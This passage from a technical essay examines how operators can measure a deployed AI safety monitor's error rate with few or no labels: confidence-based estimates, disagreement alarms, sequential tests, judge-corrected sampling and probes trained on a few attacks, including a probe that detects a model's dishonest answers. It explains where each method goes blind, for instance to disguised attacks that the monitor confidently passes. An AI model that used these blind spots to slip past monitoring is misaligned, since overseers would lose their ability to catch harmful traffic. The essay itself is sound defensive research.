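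Some of the 500 least confident verdicts can be right. If 200 of them are, then 200 of the more confident verdicts are wrong, since there are 500 wrong verdicts in total. ATC's estimate of the error rate is accurate in deployment if these two groups are the same size there too.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy on unlabeled data. On new versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 for the best earlier method. The test most relevant to a safety monitor used CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, where ATC was off by 7.1 points and the best alternative by 10.8. In a test with 17 categories of living things, ATC was off by 4.2 points when the deployment images showed the same subtypes as the source images, and by 11.4 when the subtypes were new.

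ATC fails when the monitor makes new errors with high confidence. Suppose a tenth of the traffic now consists of disguised attacks that the monitor passes with 99% confidence, while the rest is as before. The true error rises from 5% to 14.5%, but the share of low-confidence verdicts, which ATC uses as its error estimate, falls from 5% to 4.5%. That estimate would be correct if the new traffic were harmless. The confidence levels are identical in the two cases, so no method that uses only confidence can distinguish them.

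ATC can overestimate accuracy even without an attacker. Garg and colleagues prove that its estimate is accurate for a simple classifier that relies partly on a misleading feature, as long as the only change is how often that feature misleads. The estimate can be too high if the genuine feature also becomes less pronounced.

ATC also can't measure how many attacks get through when attacks are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, missing every attack adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall error, which is much less than ATC's typical estimation error, even on ImageNet. ATC might still reveal that a monitor is raising many false alarms.

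### Alarms based on disagreement

Another approach is to check whether classifiers that agree on source data start to disagree in deployment. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called D3M. D3M trains the network's last layer to learn a probability distribution over outputs for each input, instead of a single output. Sampling from that distribution gives many slightly different sets of predictions.

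To set up D3M before deployment, the developers draw many small batches of held-out source data. For each batch, they measure how often each sampled set of predictions disagrees with the model's main prediction, and record the highest disagreement rate. In deployment, the operator does the same with a batch of live inputs. If the highest rate was below 12% in 90% of the source batches, for example, a live batch with a highest rate of 20% raises an alarm. With this threshold, about 10% of batches raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. Unlike the method of Ginsberg and colleagues, which uses similar reasoning, D3M doesn't need the training data once the model is in use.

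The table shows how often several methods raised an alarm when the model's accuracy really had fallen, using batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

| Method | Tissue slides from a new hospital | Newly collected photographs | Heart patients from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89%, 99% | 40%, 74% | 38%, 69% |
| Ginsberg and colleagues' disagreement test | 97%, 96% | 37%, 83% | 24%, 82% |
| Change in the model's outputs | 16%, 87% | 7%, 12% | 13%, 46% |
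| Classifier that separates source from deployment | 11%, 59% | 3%, 4% | 15%, 98% |

The last two methods are plain shift alarms. The disagreement methods did much better than these with 10 inputs, but with 50 inputs, one of the shift alarms did best on the heart-patient dataset. D3M's detection rate on that dataset also varied widely with 50 inputs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

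D3M is supposed to stay silent when a change is harmless, whereas a plain shift alarm can be expected to go off. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy barely fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy clearly fell, and every method raised an alarm.

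D3M's theory assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same. If so, and if the correct rule is among the classifiers considered, any rise in the model's error is also a rise in its disagreement with that rule. The reverse doesn't follow, because the model may be right and the classifiers that disagree with it wrong. The paper offers a lemma for inferring a rise in error from a rise in disagreement, but no real shift can meet its condition. The lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between source and deployment inputs and ε is the model's source error. The rise cannot exceed κ, because no event's probability differs by more than that between the two distributions. An alarm therefore shows only that the model could be wrong more often.

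The absence of an alarm isn't conclusive either. D3M compares the largest disagreement in deployment with the largest on source data, so a classifier that already disagreed a lot on source data can hide a rise in disagreement from other classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate can then be about as low as the false-alarm rate, however large the batch. A more accurate model makes this less likely.

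In practice, D3M also samples each prediction from the model's own probabilities, so its disagreement rate partly measures how uncertain the model is. Attacks that the monitor confidently passes would probably not raise this rate. When harm is rare, most small batches contain no attacks.

### A running test for a monitor that keeps changing

Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. An operator who ran an independent test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests avoid this by using a confidence bound that holds at every time step at once, so the operator can check the monitor as often as they like.

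Schirmer and colleagues built such a test for models that adapt during use. It tracks the average error since deployment began, using the error of whichever version of the model was running at each step. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the source error plus a tolerance, which was 5 percentage points in most of their experiments. They limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20%.

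With labels, the lower bound would come from observed mistakes. Without them, it comes from the model's uncertainty. For classification error, the bound is essentially

average error ≥ (share of deployment verdicts that are uncertain) − (share of source verdicts that were uncertain but right)

If 20% of deployment verdicts are uncertain, and 5% of source verdicts were uncertain but correct, the monitor's error rate in deployment is at least 15%. Adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so the cutoff for "uncertain" has to change after each update. The method runs the same 1,000 labeled source examples through the updated model and picks the cutoff that best separates its mistakes from its correct answers.

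The substitution is valid when

uncertain but right in deployment ≤ uncertain but right on source data + confident but wrong in deployment

This fails if new customers write in an unfamiliar style that lowers the monitor's confidence without making it wrong. If 20% of all verdicts are uncertain but only a tenth of those are wrong, and another 2% of all verdicts are confident but wrong, the true error is 4%, and the claimed minimum of 15% could cause a false alarm. Confident errors raise the true error without raising the bound, so the bound stays valid but may be too low to trigger the alarm. The assumption therefore protects against false alarms but not undetected failures, and checking it requires labels.

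In image tests, the label-free bound stayed close to the one that used labels. Under severe noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods tested. It did not go off on unchanged images, or on satellite images where the error grew but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label. However, the bound was too loose for methods that adapt only the last layer, until Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty with another measure. The assumption also failed throughout one test of a model under severe noise, where the model, like most safety monitors, didn't adapt.

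A safety monitor could collapse into passing everything without setting off this alarm, because missing rare attacks barely affects the overall error.

Averaging since deployment also delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 20%, and the limit is 10%. The average takes another 50 days to reach the limit, even if the operator knows about every mistake. Restarting the average each month would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

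### Using a few human labels to correct a cheap judge

A small number of labels removes the need to trust the monitor's own confidence. In prediction-powered estimation, a cheap judge, such as a language model, labels all of the traffic, and people label a small random sample of it. The sample shows how far off the judge is:

estimated error = judge's figure for all traffic + (human figure on the sample − judge's figure on the sample)

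Suppose a judge labels 10,000 exchanges, and its labels imply that the monitor is wrong on 8% of them. In a sample of 200, the judge's labels imply 18 mistakes (9%) and human labels imply 12 (6%). The judge overcounts by 3 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 3%, or 5%. If the 18 include all 12 real mistakes, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the human labels alone. Reaching 1.2 without the judge would take about 170 more human labels.

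A bad judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are correct. To limit the noise, the operator can multiply both of the judge's figures by a factor η, where 0 ignores the judge and 1 gives the formula above. The best η is higher when the mistakes the judge reports tend to occur on the same examples as the real ones. The operator must choose η using earlier data, because choosing it on the current sample could bias the estimate.

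Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine this estimate with a sequential test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Each time step had one human-labeled example and 15 labeled only by a judge. They tested the method on an image classifier facing increasing noise and on a small language model that received harder questions from step 200 onward.

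| | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error passes the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm with judge and human labels | About step 760 | About step 500 |
| Alarm with human labels only | About step 800 | About step 530 |

The judge made the alarm slightly faster. In the question test, the delay after the breach fell from about 250 steps to 220, and the alarm came 300 steps after the first hard question. Better judges helped more. On average, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. These delays were measured with a generous 25% limit on false alarms, and a stricter limit would lengthen them.

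Schirmer and colleagues' label-free alarm never went off in the image test, even though the error had passed the limit. The noise was milder than in the test where the alarm had gone off within 25 steps. One human label per step was enough to detect the failure that the alarm missed with 15 unlabeled images per step.

None of these tests involved rare errors. If 0.1% of exchanges are attacks, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. The correction would still work for the overall error or the false-positive rate, but it would provide almost no information about missed attacks.

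### What labels cost when harm is rare

The operator needs harmful examples to measure how many attacks the monitor misses. If it misses a share m of attacks, the chance that it catches all n attacks in a random sample is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. So if the monitor catches all 300 attacks in a random sample, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of attacks.

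At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 300 attacks takes about 300,000 random labels. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. At the harassment rate that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, finding 300 would take about 3.5 million labels. The attacks also have to be independent, because 300 copies of one jailbreak template provide little more information than one copy.

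A rough estimate of the true-positive rate needs fewer labels. About 30 attacks are usually enough to tell a rate of 80% from one of 50%. If one example in 1,000 is an attack, finding 30 means labeling about 30,000 random examples. An operator can also write 300 attacks and send them through the live monitor. This takes far less work, but the result applies only to attacks like those the operator thought of.

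The obvious way to save labels is to look where attacks are likely to be. Take the first section's bell-curve monitor, with mean scores of 0 for benign exchanges and 3.17 for harmful ones, a threshold of 2.33 and a prevalence of 0.1%. Out of 100,000 exchanges:

| Score | Exchanges | Harmful | Labels per attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 or higher (flagged) | 1,079 | 80 | 13 |
| 1.33 to 2.33 | 8,200 | 17 | 490 |
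| Below 1.33 | 90,700 | 3 | 28,000 |

Labeling flagged traffic finds attacks quickly, but only attacks the monitor already catches. Labels are more useful in the score band just below the threshold, which contains 17 of the 20 missed attacks. Finding one there takes about 490 labels, compared with 4,900 when sampling at random from everything the monitor passes. Because the operator knows the rate at which each band was sampled, weighting each label by the inverse of that rate gives an unbiased estimate for all traffic.

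This plan works well if the scores still behave as they did on the source data. But suppose a new disguise gives attacks very low scores. If the operator labels 3,000 exchanges from the lowest band and finds no attacks, up to 0.1% of that band could still be harmful, with 95% confidence. That is 91 attacks per 100,000 exchanges, nearly as many as in the whole table. Even with perfect knowledge of the other two bands, the true-positive rate could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The operator would need about 27,000 labels from the lowest band alone to reduce the upper limit on hidden attacks to 10.

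An operator who samples by score saves labels by assuming that low-scoring traffic is nearly all harmless, which is part of what they want to check. The operator can partly address this by also labeling some low-scoring exchanges chosen for other reasons, such as a user report, an account that was later suspended, or a flag from a detector that reads different inputs. These exchanges can reveal a kind of attack that the monitor misses, but the operator can't use them to estimate how common that attack is without knowing how likely each exchange was to be selected.

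### Fitting a probe to a handful of attacks

If an audit finds three attacks that the monitor missed, those attacks can also be used as training examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied how to train a probe when one class is this scarce. They compared training on a few positives and equally few negatives with training on the same positives and many negatives.

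One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negative examples in the larger set. The other was to detect when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave dishonest answers under pressure, with 340 negatives. For dishonesty, they kept only questions the model had answered correctly without pressure, so that the probe would detect dishonesty rather than ignorance. They repeated the training with ten random splits of the data. The table shows the average gain from using many negatives, first in AUROC and then in the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

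| Test data | 1 to 10 positives | 50 to 150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045, +9.3 points | 0.000, +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055, +3.4 points | +0.007, +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages (trained on emails) | +0.012, −3.1 points | −0.011, −5.9 points |

Extra negative examples clearly helped when there were few positives and the test data resembled the training data. On text messages, which the probes had not seen in training, the true-positive rate fell. An operator whose traffic keeps changing should not rely on this improvement.

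Doubling the number of positives with synthetic spam written by GPT-4o-mini raised AUROC by 0.026 and the true-positive rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples did. Using synthetic spam to increase the positives ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, perhaps because they began to learn the style of the generated text. Larger models also tended to need fewer positives.

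These averages cover only the five types of probe with the highest AUROC, and an operator with three attacks couldn't reliably tell which types those are. Spam is also an easy concept for a modern language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge. Live traffic contains plenty of negatives, but they aren't labeled. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 1,750 random exchanges contain about two attacks on average. Treating those attacks as benign could do real damage when there are only three positives, so it would be worth reviewing the exchanges that look most like the known attacks.

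### What a few labels can settle

A few labels can answer some questions that no amount of unlabeled data can. In the example of stored passwords and new accounts, the operator can find out which feature matters by labeling a few commands that have only one of them. In the self-training example, the scores alone didn't show whether the threshold belonged above or below the training company's questions. Labeling five of those questions would usually settle this, and the operator could then set the threshold at 4.5.

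When harm is rare, an operator can also restore a false-positive rate of 1% with about 110 labels. The operator takes 10,000 recent exchanges, nearly all of which must be benign, has reviewers read them from the highest score down until they have found 100 benign ones, and sets the threshold at that point. The resulting rate is typically within about 0.1 percentage points of the target. As with re-setting the threshold after a model update, this doesn't measure how many attacks the monitor now misses.

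A few labels can't make up for a feature that the monitor doesn't read. In the database example, they can show that the command has become dangerous, but they can't help the monitor tell a production machine from a test machine, because it sees only the command. The labels reveal the danger only if reviewers can see the machine's name. Reviewers who see only the command will probably label every run as routine, which would make the measured error zero.
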